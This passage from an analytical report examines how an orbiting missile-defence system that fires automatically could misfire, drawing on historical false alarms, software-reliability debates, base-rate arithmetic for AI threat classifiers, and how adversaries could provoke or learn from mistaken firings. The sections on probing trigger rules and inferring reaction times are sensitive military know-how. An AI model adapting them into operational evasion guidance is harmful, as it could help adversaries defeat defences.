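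An interceptor called off after launch has already left its satellite and burned much of its fuel. It cannot go back, so each false start costs the defender about $22 million at the budget office's price. A 30-second pause costs far more, because stopping ten solid-fuelled missiles would then take 20,000 more interceptors. A defender who launched early could waste nearly that many in five years before pausing became cheaper. The office already expects to replace almost 1,600 satellites a year as they wear out, and ten false starts would add less than 1 per cent to that.

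Sending the nearest interceptor after a harmless rocket may leave none nearby to stop a real missile, and that gap could matter more than the money spent. Other interceptors would arrive within a few minutes, but an attacker could launch a cheap rocket first and the real missiles seconds later. An opponent who saw an interceptor accelerating towards its rocket also could not know that an officer might still call it off.

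## How often an automatic system would fire at something that is not an attack

Nobody has launched a nuclear missile at another country, but harmless rockets go up nearly every day. Governments and companies attempted about 320 launches into orbit in 2025, and armed forces and research institutes fired many more rockets that were not meant to reach orbit. Even software that rarely misread a launch could therefore raise more false alarms than true ones. It could also raise an alarm when there was no rocket.

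### What can look like an attack

Space launches are the most common source of confusion. In its first minute, a space rocket produces a bright plume that climbs and speeds up, much like a missile's. Some space rockets are converted missiles, such as Russia's Dnepr, an SS-18 that launched satellites until 2015. The launch site usually helps to tell a space launch from a missile, but Plesetsk, in northern Russia, is both a spaceport and a missile test site, and rockets from there can head north over the Arctic, roughly towards North America.

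A missile test is harder to recognise as harmless, because it differs from an attack only in where the missile will land. Explosions and large fires are easier to rule out. A burning gas pipeline is bright in infrared but does not climb, so software that tracks a heat source for several seconds should reject it. Natural objects have also caused false alarms. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes one in 1960, when an American radar in Greenland picked up the rising Moon, and another in 1983, when a Soviet satellite detected sunlight.

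Opponents can also try to deceive the software by making a harmless rocket look like an attack or by disguising an attack as a harmless launch. Because an attack can be disguised, a defender cannot fully rely on launch announcements. Governments announce most space launches and many missile tests beforehand, and the software could be set not to fire at any rocket that matched an announcement. An attacker who knew this could announce a space launch and fire a missile instead.

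In 1979 and 1980, American warning centres held 1,500 to 2,000 conference calls a year about signals from their sensors, and officers judged fewer than 100 a year to be possible threats to North America. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which runs the warning system, estimated that computers and communications equipment also produced false information two or three times a year. Nobody kept a record of those faults until June 1980.

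### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1995

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a full-scale Soviet attack. It looked convincing because the missiles seemed to be heading for command centres, nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, according to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015). A simulated attack from a training tape had got into the live warning system, as Wright (2016) explains in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* Kimball (2019) reports that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert and that the emergency command aircraft took off. The alarm lasted about six minutes by most accounts, and ended when officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no launches.

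A faulty chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command centres to check that the circuits worked, and each message had a space for the number of incoming missiles, normally zero. The chip began to put the digit 2 in some of those spaces. At about 2:25 in the morning, Washington time, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed 200. By 2:27 the command had sent bomber crews to start their engines.

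NORAD reported at 2:28 that no sensor had detected a launch, but false numbers kept appearing on screens elsewhere, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off at 2:51. At 2:54 NORAD formally answered that there was no attack. The last alert ended at 2:58, 33 minutes after the first false display. Engineers then tried to reproduce the fault, and it returned on 6 June, when Strategic Air Command again sent crews to their aircraft and took 17 minutes to end its alert.

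Accounts differ on the date of the well-known telephone call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* places it in November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because the November alarm came in mid-morning, though if the call came at 3 a.m., the June alarm was already over.

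GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that poor management had left NORAD with computers that could not meet its growing needs. In 1985 GAO told a congressional committee that a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures had caused the false warnings, and that fixing these problems had cost over $16 million.

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Its speed and path on a Russian warning radar resembled those of a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The alarm ended after several minutes, when officers could see that the rocket was moving away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.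 Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crew. Writers still disagree about how close Russia came to responding.

These failures would have had different effects on a space-based defence. The faulty chip in 1980 would probably not have caused a firing, because it changed only a count of missiles, and an interceptor needs a position to aim at. A similar fault in the link that carries arming orders would be more serious. The training tape in 1979 could have caused a mistaken firing if it had fed simulated tracks to the battle management software, unless each interceptor first had to detect a plume with its own sensor. The rocket in 1995 would have passed that check because it had a real plume.

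During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the sensor data were correct throughout, and people ended the alarms by checking that data. On 3 June 1980, NORAD gave its first all-clear about three minutes after the false display, by which time a solid-fuelled missile would have burned out. Soon afterwards, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a memo published by TIME that the automated parts of the warning system might mislead "from time to time", but that nobody would take "irretrievable actions" on ambiguous computer information. Firing an interceptor automatically is irretrievable unless someone can call the interceptor off in flight.

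### The dispute about untested software

A defence could also fire because of an error in its own program. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust such a program. The paper consists of eight short essays that he submitted with his resignation from the Pentagon's panel. He did not oppose military work, and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft.

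His argument starts from a difference between software and most other things engineers build. A slightly heavier load bends a bridge only slightly more, so an engineer can test a few loads and trust the bridge at those in between. In a program, changing one digit can lead to a completely different action. Even simple programs have too many cases to test them all. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study by an agency that advised Congress, quotes a calculation that trying every sum on an eight-digit pocket calculator, at one a second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

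Programmers make software reliable by letting people use it and correcting what goes wrong. Parnas recalled that helicopters took programmers out to Navy ships, and that notes on software errors covered the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. Programmers could not do this for a missile defence, because the war would be over before anyone could correct the program. They would also have to guess what the enemy's missiles and decoys were like, and which of the defence's satellites would still be working.

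He did not expect mathematical proofs to help. The programs that people had proved correct by 1985 were well under 500 lines long, and a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be wrong. He also expected little from artificial intelligence, which then often meant programs that followed rules of thumb collected from human experts. He wrote that such programs handled the obvious cases, but "one never knows when the program will fail".

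In July 1985, John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, drafted a reply to Parnas titled *Computing for SDI*. It objected that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but it answers only part of Parnas's argument, and not his harder point that nobody knew what the specification should contain.

The panel he had left, the Eastport Study Group, accepted in its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) that there could never be a full-scale test short of war, but pointed out that the same was true of America's nuclear missiles. People trust those missiles because engineers can test them one at a time. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can apply that rate to the whole force, since one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. The panel wanted small battle groups partly so that engineers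 could test one group and infer how the whole system would perform.

This answers Parnas better on missed missiles than on mistaken firing. If a defence had 100 groups that decided independently, and each fired by mistake once in 1,000 years, some group would fire by mistake about once every ten years. Each mistake would involve fewer interceptors than a failure of one central computer, but mistakes would happen more often. The groups would also probably run the same program. As the Office of Technology Assessment noted, copies of a faulty program fail in the same way under the same conditions, so a rocket that caused one group to fire by mistake could cause every group in range to do the same.

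Engineers can require different programs to agree before anything fires, but the links between those programs can fail too. The Office of Technology Assessment cites the space shuttle, which had four computers running identical software and a fifth running a different program as a backup. On an early launch attempt, the fifth could not synchronise with the others, and NASA postponed the flight about 20 minutes before lift-off. That failure was safe because the shuttle was still on the ground. A defence that did not fire when its computers disagreed would likewise be safe from mistaken firing, but it would miss some real attacks.

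After hearing both sides, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that there was a "significant probability", which it explained as one "large enough to take seriously", of catastrophic failure the first time the system was used in a real war. This was a strong warning to Congress but not a prediction that the system would fail, and the Heritage Foundation rightly complained that newspapers had read it as one. Programme officials replied that the United States had put Minuteman missiles and the Aegis ship defence into service without testing either as a complete system.

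Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive at AT&T Bell Laboratories who supported the programme, cited the telephone network as evidence that battle management on this scale could work. But engineers who maintained the network's switching systems told Congress that new equipment rarely worked reliably when first connected, and that new software had about one error per thousand lines despite rigorous testing. They could correct those errors, though the network lost some calls in the process.

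The study defined a catastrophic failure as losing at least 90 per cent of the system's performance, which would mean missing nearly everything. It treated safety separately, and warned that an unsafe defence might accidentally destroy a satellite, a space station or a shuttle. Software safety had no standard measure in 1988. The programme was spending little on the problem. Of about $276 million for battle management, the study traced $4.6 million to proving programs correct and $3.1 million to keeping systems working when parts fail.

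### Proofs and machine learning since the 1980s

Mathematical proof of software has advanced much further than Parnas expected. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years. With AI models, such proofs now take much less work to write.

Proofs could prevent some mistaken firings. Engineers can write exact rules, such as that no order to fire may leave the computer unless the defence is armed, or that exercise data may never reach the weapons, and then prove that the program follows them. A proof of the second rule might have stopped the 1979 alarm. But proofs usually assume that the hardware works, so a proof about the software alone would not have stopped the alarm of June 1980. Parnas's objection about specifications also still applies to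 the most important decision, whether an attack is under way, because nobody can define an attack exactly in terms of heat and motion, and so nobody can prove that a program recognises one.

Programs that make that decision may now learn from examples instead of following rules written by experts. An engineer can train such a program on thousands of recorded launches, then count its mistakes on others it has not seen. This is an advantage over the systems Parnas criticised, though it is still hard to predict which unusual launch will fool the program. Developers have plenty of recordings of space launches and missile tests but none of a nuclear attack, so they have to use tests and simulations instead.

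Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the Pentagon invited companies in September 2026 to offer new software of this kind. The AI would combine satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports into alerts, each with a confidence score. According to the request, existing tools struggle to tell apart objects that are close together and to keep up with new threats. The new software must display a result within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. In a boost-phase defence, five seconds would use about a sixth of the 30-second pause that most studies allow.

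The alerts are meant to support either human analysts or "automated workflows", so a company could not tell from the request whether a person would check its results. Peck gives no error rate for the existing tools and no maximum error rate for the new ones. The only stated requirement is a significant improvement in speed and accuracy over present systems, which is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate those systems are.

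### Why most alarms would be false

Without published error rates, we have to use invented ones. Suppose that there are 500 harmless launches a year, that the software mistakes one in 1,000 of them for an attack, and that there is one real attack a century, which it always detects. It would then raise 0.5 false alarms a year and 0.01 true ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.5) ≈ 2 per cent.

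The software in this example correctly identifies 99.9 per cent of harmless launches, yet 98 per cent of its alarms are false. If it were always armed and fired at every alarm, it would fire by mistake about once every two years. Whether a 2 per cent chance of a real attack justifies firing depends on the harm a mistaken shot would do. In the earlier calculation of the firing threshold, that chance was more than enough if a mistaken shot was nearly harmless, but too low if the shot had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a nuclear war.

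The table shows how the figure changes. Only the launch count for 2025 is real.

| Situation | Harmless launches | Share misread | Chance of an attack | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 500 a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 a year | 2% |
| Launches to orbit in 2025 | 320 a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 a year | 3% |
| The same, plus one false alarm a year from faulty equipment | 320 a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 a year | 0.8% |
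| A week of crisis | 10 a week | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 that week | 50% |
| A week of crisis with more confusing launches | 10 a week | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 that week | 9% |

More than half of the launches in 2025 were American, and American software would presumably be given the details of those in advance. Leaving them out would cut the real launch count to roughly 150 and raise the chance that an alarm was real to about 6 per cent. But the count should also be raised to include missile tests and research rockets like the one in 1995, which are among the easiest to mistake for an attack.

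Faulty equipment could matter more than either correction. One false alarm a year from a faulty chip or cable would outnumber all the misread launches in the example, and around 1980 NORAD estimated two or three such alarms a year. Modern equipment may be far more reliable, and most such faults would not produce a track that an interceptor could aim at. Still, a developer who worked only on recognising rockets could miss the larger source of error.

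In the week of crisis, an alarm is as likely to be true as false, although the sensors and software are the same. The whole increase comes from people's belief that an attack has become more likely. If that belief is wrong and the true chance that week is 1 in 10,000, an alarm is only about 1 per cent likely to be real. The software may also misread more launches in a crisis, as in the last row, when officials are most inclined to believe it.

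Confidence scores can make false alarms seem much rarer than they are. Suppose that a developer trains the software in the example on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless launches. An alarm would then get a score of 99.9 per cent, because nearly every alarm in the training data was correct. In ordinary use, the same alarm would have a 2 per cent chance of being real. The developer can adjust the score for how rare attacks are, but someone first has to judge how likely an attack is that week, which no sensor can measure.

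An alarm about many missiles is more credible than an alarm about one, provided that the errors are independent. Software that misreads one launch in 1,000 would almost never misread ten within a minute by chance. But the training tape in 1979 and the faulty chip in 1980 each caused false alarms about hundreds or thousands of missiles. A system that delayed firing at a lone missile but fired immediately at a salvo would therefore protect against misread rocket launches, but would be most exposed to faults like these. Checking that two separate kinds of sensor agree would help with both problems, if there were time.

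Arming the defence only when officials expect trouble would also reduce mistakes, though any mistake would then come during a crisis. If it could fire automatically for two weeks a year, about 19 of the 500 harmless launches would fall in that time, and at the same error rate it would fire by mistake about once in 50 years.

### What tests could establish

The most useful test would be to run the software on real launches with the weapons locked. If it makes no mistakes in N trials, a common statistical rule lets us be about 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 3 ÷ N. To show that it misreads fewer than one launch in 1,000, the Pentagon would have to run it on 3,000 harmless launches without a mistake, which would take over nine years at the 2025 launch rate.

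Engineers could shorten this by replaying recordings of old launches, but recordings from older satellites may differ from what the new ones would detect. Updates are another difficulty because, as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, a program's record of failures no longer applies once someone changes the program. Replaying every recording after each change would restore some confidence, at least about the kinds of launch recorded.

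False alarms from equipment faults are harder to estimate, because they depend on how long the system runs, not on how many rockets it watches. By the same rule, ten years without a false alarm would show only that faults cause fewer than about three every ten years. Showing that they cause fewer than one a century would take 300 years without a false alarm. Engineers can, and often should, break parts deliberately to see what happens, but this tests only the parts they think to break.

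Simulated attacks can test how the software behaves when hundreds of missiles rise at once, which real launches cannot. The Eastport Study Group wanted to keep feeding simulated data through the satellites and weapons even after they were in service. The Heritage Foundation liked such tests because the computer could not distinguish a simulated attack from a real one, but this also caused the false alarm of 1979. The tests would need a lock on the weapons that did not depend on the software being tested.

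The programme's own review of its testing methods in the 1980s, *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative*, found that the technology it expected to have would fall short of what it needed. The Pentagon has said more about its intentions for Golden Dome than about its results. Lieutenant General Gibson said at a conference in August that the summer's two tests covered the largest distances officials had ever tried, DefenseScoop reported. He said of the tests to come, "We want to learn where failure is", but did not say whether anyone had counted false alarms.

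Even a perfect peacetime record would come mostly from launches by people who were not trying to fool the system. A test team can play an opponent, but it can try only the tricks it knows. A new Russian or Chinese missile could also force the Pentagon to change the software, and much of the record would then have to be built up again.

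## What a mistaken firing would do and what it would show an opponent

Suppose that in peacetime a Soyuz rocket lifts off from Plesetsk with a weather satellite and heads north. Someone has left the defence armed, and its software wrongly classifies the rocket as a missile bound for North America. The defence fires two interceptors, the number the Congressional Budget Office allowed for each missile, and about two minutes later one of them hits the rocket.

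### Wreckage, crews and debris

The part of the interceptor that hits the rocket might weigh 30 kilograms without fuel. At a closing speed of 10 kilometres a second, it has the energy of about a third of a tonne of TNT, enough to break up any rocket. If the rocket carries only a satellite, the loss is mostly financial. A dedicated Falcon 9 launch now costs $74 million, according to Stein and colleagues, and a large satellite can cost several times that.

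If an interceptor hit a crewed rocket by mistake, the crew might survive, because a capsule can pull away from a failing booster. A Soyuz capsule did this about two minutes after launch in October 2018, and both people on board survived. But engineers designed that escape system for engine failures, and the crew's chances after a collision would depend on where the interceptor struck. Crewed launches are the easiest to protect in advance, since there are few of them and governments announce them early.

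Orbital debris would probably be a minor problem. A rocket still climbing has not reached orbital speed, so nearly all of its wreckage falls back within the hour. Pieces of the interceptor could stay up longer, but air drag is strong at these heights. When the US Navy destroyed a failing American satellite about 250 kilometres up in 2008, most of the fragments came down within weeks. China had destroyed one of its own satellites at about 850 kilometres a year earlier, and many of those fragments are still in orbit.

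Falling debris could matter more. Lockheed Martin promises in *Extending the Shield Upward* (2026) that an interceptor would destroy a missile "over enemy territory". That is an advantage in a war, but in peacetime it would mean that an American weapon had struck a Russian rocket above Russia. If the target was a missile on a test flight, its dummy warhead might survive and fall short, as Stein and colleagues fear real warheads could. The dummy would not cause a nuclear explosion, but it is heavy and would come down at high speed somewhere along the missile's route, which for a North Korean test could be in Japan.

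### How large a gap one volley leaves

The two interceptors cost $44 million at the budget office's price and make up about 0.03 per cent of a constellation of 7,800. But the defence needs 20 interceptors within reach of Plesetsk to take two shots at each of ten missiles. After the mistaken firing it has 18, enough for two shots at each of nine.

A false alarm about ten missiles would be much worse, because all 20 interceptors might launch. Lamb and colleagues estimate that orbital motion would bring in replacements within about 200 seconds. We can check this with their figures. A satellite 300 kilometres up passes over the ground at about 7.4 kilometres a second. The interceptors' reach against a solid-fuelled missile is about 398 kilometres, so a satellite crosses the circle they cover in at most 108 seconds. Against a slower liquid-fuelled missile, the reach is about 800 kilometres and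 a crossing takes up to 216 seconds. The gap over the launch site would therefore last about two to four minutes, though some interceptors from just outside the circle would arrive early in that period.

The gap persists after it leaves the launch site. Stein and colleagues point out that the missing interceptors would probably have been in different orbits, so firing them leaves thin coverage rather than a hole. But if the satellites all circle at the same height, they return to the same arrangement after every orbit, and the empty places come together again. By then the Earth has turned, so the gap re-forms about 1,150 kilometres further west at the latitude of Plesetsk. Roughly once a day it would come within 600 kilometres of the original site. Controllers could fill it before long, because lowering a neighbouring satellite by 10 kilometres moves it forward about 1,500 kilometres along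 its orbit in a day.

A government could hardly use a gap this short unless it had planned for the firing, because ordering a nuclear attack takes minutes even when leaders are ready. Stein and colleagues describe an attacker that launches missiles from silos, waits for the nearest interceptors to go after them, and then fires mobile missiles from further along the satellites' path. By the arithmetic above, mobile launchers 1,500 kilometres along that path would fire about 200 seconds after the silos. Stein and colleagues add that a constellation with several sets of orbital tracks could guard against this.

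### What an opponent could learn

Losing a few satellites for a few minutes is therefore a small harm. A mistaken firing could do more lasting damage by showing an opponent how the defence works. This argument has no clear author. Rycroft and other critics of the 1980s warned that a computer might start a war, but did not ask what an enemy would learn from a mistaken firing that did not start one. Gopalaswamy and Dant come closest when they ask what happens once an adversary has learned what makes Golden Dome more automatic, but they do not discuss a mistaken firing.

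The argument follows fairly naturally from the Pentagon's stated reasons for building a defence. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1988 that the first phase of the Strategic Defense Initiative was supposed to work by "reducing the confidence of Soviet planners" about how an attack would turn out. If a defence deters partly because opponents don't know how well it works, anything that lets them find out weakens it as a deterrent.

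The owner of a rocket hit by mistake would be very well placed to learn about the defence, because it would know the launch time to a fraction of a second and receive the rocket's own measurements until impact.

| What the opponent learns | How it could find out | How long the information stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Infrared satellites see the interceptors' engines light | Years if the sensors set the limit, days if it is a software setting |
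| What sets the defence off | The opponent knows the rocket's heat, path and launch site exactly | Until the next change to the software |
| How many interceptors answer one launch | Counting the plumes | Until officials change the rule |
| Which orbits are thin | Tracking the satellites that fired | A few days |
| How commands travel | Recording radio signals in the seconds before ignition | Years, if a change needs new satellites |
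| How often interceptors miss | Radar, and signals from the rocket | Until engineers improve the interceptor |

Reaction time is probably the most valuable thing an opponent could learn from a mistaken firing, because missile designers could use it to work out how fast a missile has to burn. An interceptor in a 300-kilometre orbit needs about 45 seconds to come down to a missile, and has to arrive about 5 seconds before the missile's engines stop. If interceptors leave 45 seconds after the missile's launch, a missile that burns for 95 seconds is safe from them. If they leave after 75 seconds because someone is deciding whether to fire, a burn of 125 seconds is short enough. A country that learned this could avoid much of the extra weight and expense of a faster-burning missile.

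An opponent could work out much of what a mistaken firing would reveal without seeing one. Lamb and colleagues published their estimates of detection and tracking times, and the Pentagon was fairly open about the subject in the 1980s. The Christian Science Monitor's *People in the `star wars' cockpit* reported an official timeline in which sensors would register an attack after about 30 seconds and interceptors would leave after about 58. A real firing would also show whether the United States in practice uses those seconds to let a person decide, which no outside calculation can establish.

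An opponent would learn less from one firing about what triggers the defence. It would know that this rocket had triggered it, but not which of the rocket's features mattered. It could find out only by launching more rockets with small differences. If the software fired at rockets heading within a certain range of directions, seven launches could locate one edge of a 90-degree range to within a degree, since each launch halves the remaining uncertainty. Real software would weigh many features together, though, and American engineers would presumably notice the pattern before the seventh launch.

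A miss would tell an opponent more about the interceptors' reliability than a hit would. Suppose the opponent thinks it equally likely that the interceptors work 90 per cent of the time or 50 per cent. After one hit, it should put the probability of the 90 per cent figure at 64 per cent. After one miss, that probability should fall to 17 per cent, and if two interceptors missed for unrelated reasons, to about 4 per cent.

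The satellites' orbits are hardly secret, because anyone with good radars or telescopes can track thousands of satellites. A firing would show which ones carried working interceptors, but that matters only if the United States had mixed in empty satellites as decoys.

The case for serious harm is therefore narrower than the list suggests and depends mostly on reaction time, the command links and embarrassing misses. The Pentagon can also change software settings after a mistake, and its engineers would learn from the firing too, with better data on their own interceptors than the opponent has. An opponent that learns of a weakness may still be unable to exploit it. In the 1980s, the Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Many Problems in Countering a U.S. Strategic Defense System* argued that countermeasures were harder to develop, and less effective, than critics of the programme claimed.

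Some designs would reveal information more often. If the United States adopted the early launches that Priedhorsky and Wells propose and let an officer call off interceptors in flight, every mistaken launch would show an opponent how quickly the system reacts, even though nothing was hit.

### Provoking a firing on purpose

If a firing would give an opponent useful information, the opponent has a reason to provoke one. Armed forces provoked each other's air defences for this purpose throughout the Cold War. American aircraft known as ferrets flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to get Soviet crews to switch on their radars so that the aircraft could record the signals. The recordings showed where the radars were and how to jam them. Soviet fighters shot down some of the aircraft, and many airmen died.

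Gene Poteat, an engineer on the CIA's Project Palladium, later described a safer method the agency used in the early 1960s. The project's teams sent false echoes into Soviet-built radars so that the operators saw an aircraft that did not exist. American listening posts intercepted the operators' reports, which showed how small an object the radars could detect.

The closest parallel to a provoked interceptor comes from Vietnam. In February 1966 the US Air Force flew a drone over North Vietnam so that a Soviet-built SA-2 missile battery would fire at it and preferably destroy it. Before a missile destroyed it, the drone transmitted the missile's guidance and fuze signals to an American aircraft at a safe distance. Those signals helped engineers build equipment to protect pilots.

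In June 1982 Israel sent decoy drones towards Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley to provoke a response and open a gap in Syria's air defences. The Syrian crews turned on their radars and fired, and Israeli forces then destroyed most of the batteries in a few hours.

A research rocket could serve the same purpose as the drone against an orbiting defence. Stein and colleagues worry that China could use such rockets to deplete the constellation, but a country that wanted information would need only a few. It would have every right to launch an uncrewed rocket over its own territory or the open sea. If the Americans shot the rocket down, they would have attacked a scientific rocket in peacetime. The owner could complain to the United Nations, and its engineers could study the recordings of the interception.

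The defender can make it harder for an opponent to learn from a provoked firing. Armed forces commonly keep certain radar settings for wartime so that an enemy cannot record them in peacetime. Guetlein's sliding scale would have a similar effect, perhaps unintentionally. If a person approves every shot in peacetime, a decoy launched then would reveal only the slow setting, or draw no shot at all. To see the fast setting, an opponent would have to launch its decoy during a crisis, when the Americans might mistake it for the start of an attack and strike back as well as firing interceptors. That risk would probably make most governments hesitate.

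Provocations can also make later mistakes more likely. In April 1983 American naval aircraft reportedly flew over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils, and Moscow punished local air-defence officers for failing to respond. That September, on a night when an American reconnaissance aircraft had been flying nearby, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people aboard. The officers involved had learned that it was dangerous not to fire. Rycroft cites the shootdown as proof that Soviet systems failed too. Repeated decoys might make an automatic defence more or less ready to fire, because engineers would tighten its rules after a wasted shot and loosen them after it failed to fire at a rocket it should have attacked.

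### Whether a visible success would deter

Supporters of missile defence could reply that an accidental hit would be the best demonstration the system ever had, because it would have destroyed a rocket without any of the preparation that makes people doubt official tests. John McCarthy made the general point in *Computing for SDI*, his draft reply to Parnas: "Perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect." After such a hit, an attacker who had thought that interceptors never worked would have to reconsider.

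This is most convincing for a country with few missiles. If North Korea were considering firing two or three to frighten the United States, one demonstrated hit might be enough to spoil the plan, and North Korea would struggle to build faster missiles in response. Russia and China would learn much less from it. Both already assume that an American interceptor can hit a single rocket under good conditions. They need to know whether the defence can cope with dozens at once, and they would learn nothing about that from a hit on a lone weather-satellite launcher. In the 1980s, the Los Angeles Times' *Through the Holes in ‘Star Wars’* argued that most warheads in a large Soviet attack would get through even if the defence worked essentially as planned.

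The same event would also show that the owner could not control the weapon. That might crudely deter an opponent, since people keep clear of dangerous machines. But deterrence also requires the opponent to believe it will be safe if it does not attack, and the Soyuz had not attacked anyone.

### An interceptor or an anti-satellite weapon?

Russian officers would see interceptors fire their engines in orbit but would not at first know why. Lamb and colleagues warn that orbiting interceptors would be "potent anti-satellite weapons" that could reach every satellite, including those in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. Reaching geosynchronous orbit from a low orbit takes about 2.4 kilometres a second of extra speed, and the interceptors in their calculations can gain four. That flight would take around five hours, but interceptors might reach satellites in low orbits within minutes.

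Griffin expected satellites to be easier targets than rising missiles, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* notes that decoys are much less of a problem for attackers of satellites than for missile defences. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2011) noted that a country could use missile defence tests in place of anti-satellite tests, and argued that only banning both would close this loophole.

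Rivals distrusted an American shot in 2008 even though the United States had announced and explained it in advance. The target was an American satellite, USA-193, which had failed soon after launch and still carried toxic hydrazine fuel, the official reason for destroying it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, General James Cartwright announced the plan on 14 February, and the cruiser Lake Erie fired a missile defence interceptor at the satellite six days later. The federation doubted the official reason, since about 70 tons of debris fall from orbit every year without hurting anybody. NIPP (2022), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, accepts the reason and calls the label "ASAT test" misleading, but acknowledges that Russian and Chinese officials criticised the shot as a demonstration. If they distrusted an announced shot at an American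 satellite, they are unlikely to be more trusting of an unannounced shot at their own rocket.

On 14 September 2026 the Secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, said that the United States already has "space control weapons" in orbit, as Gopalaswamy and Dant report. This makes it harder for Russia to interpret a mistaken firing charitably, because an officer who sees a satellite fire has to consider that it may not belong to the missile defence. The Americans faced a similar uncertainty after China fired a weapon from orbit in October.

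With good tracking, an observer might be able to tell within a minute whether an interceptor was aimed at a rocket or a satellite, because a boost-phase interceptor has to dive towards the atmosphere, whereas one aimed at a satellite would usually fly level or climb. The worst case is a firing caused by a false signal when no rocket has left the ground, since an opponent would see no reason for it. Twenty interceptors heading for empty sky above a missile field could look like the start of a first strike. Soviet planners had a specific reason to suspect this, because in 1982 High Frontier, a private American group that promoted space-based defences, proposed firing the interceptors before any Soviet missile had been launched, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

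A mistaken firing would be more dangerous if both sides had armed constellations. The Office of Technology Assessment found in 1988 that the programme had not seriously studied this case, and warned that such a situation could place "a high premium on striking first at the other ...". A country that saw its rival fire some interceptors by mistake would have a reason to shoot at the rest immediately.

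### Missiles that went astray

No country has fired a space-based interceptor by mistake, so the best evidence comes from other weapons. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which crashed near Mian Channu, 124 kilometres inside Pakistan, without killing anyone. Pakistan's armed forces announced the incident the next day, and India admitted it the day after, blaming a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan complained that India had not used the military hotline. Press reports later said that Pakistan had prepared to fire a missile in return but held back because something about the incident looked wrong. India's air force dismissed three officers for not following procedures.

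It is encouraging that two nuclear-armed rivals avoided fighting after a real missile strike, even though one of them said nothing for two days. Other cases ended peacefully too. In December 1984 a Soviet target missile flew over Norway, a NATO member, and crashed in Finland, and the Soviet Union apologised. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early reports blamed Russia, but by the next day Polish and NATO leaders thought it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile.

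The Przewodów missile was a defensive weapon, but it came from a friend. The case of the American cruiser Vincennes is a closer match because its crew shot down an airliner belonging to an adversary, Iran, killing all 290 people aboard. Iran's government insisted that the Americans had done it deliberately. It did not retaliate with a major attack, but it was exhausted by eight years of war with Iraq and much weaker than the United States. Russia and China would have more ways to respond.

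The comparison with 2022 is also weak because the BrahMos missile landed in open country and destroyed little, whereas an interceptor would destroy something valuable, possibly with a crew aboard. The BrahMos was alone, so Pakistani officers could wait to see whether more followed, but several interceptors might leave at once. Relations between India and Pakistan were also fairly calm that week, while an orbiting defence is most likely to be set to fire automatically during a crisis.

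There have also been too few comparable accidents to estimate reliably how likely one is to start a war. If 20 had all ended without a war, we could be 95 per cent confident only that the chance was below about 14 per cent for each. Whether it is sensible to fire at doubtful launches depends on whether that chance is nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and we would need far more cases to tell.

An early admission would probably help more than anything else, and India's delay in admitting its mistake was the most dangerous part of it. But the Americans can admit a mistake only once they know they have made one. For the first few minutes after an automatic firing, the officers on duty might believe the defence had just stopped a real attack and be warning the president to expect more missiles.

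## What a person can add in a few seconds

An officer who had to approve each shot might have stopped those interceptors before they left. But the officer would have seen little that the software had not already used: a track leaving Plesetsk, a rough path over the Arctic and a label identifying the rocket as a missile. Studies of boost-phase defence usually allow 30 seconds for the decision, while one proposed law on autonomous weapons would require only 5. A 60-second pause would require at least six times as many interceptors as no pause.

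Nobody has had to approve a boost-phase shot, so the nearest evidence comes from officers who had to judge an apparent attack in a few minutes or less, and from experiments on people who work with automatic systems.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off at Serpukhov-15, the station near Moscow where Soviet officers watched satellite data for American launches, and a display showed the word "LAUNCH". Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) quotes Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, as saying that he and his team were in shock for 15 seconds. Within minutes the siren sounded again, and eventually the computer showed five missiles.

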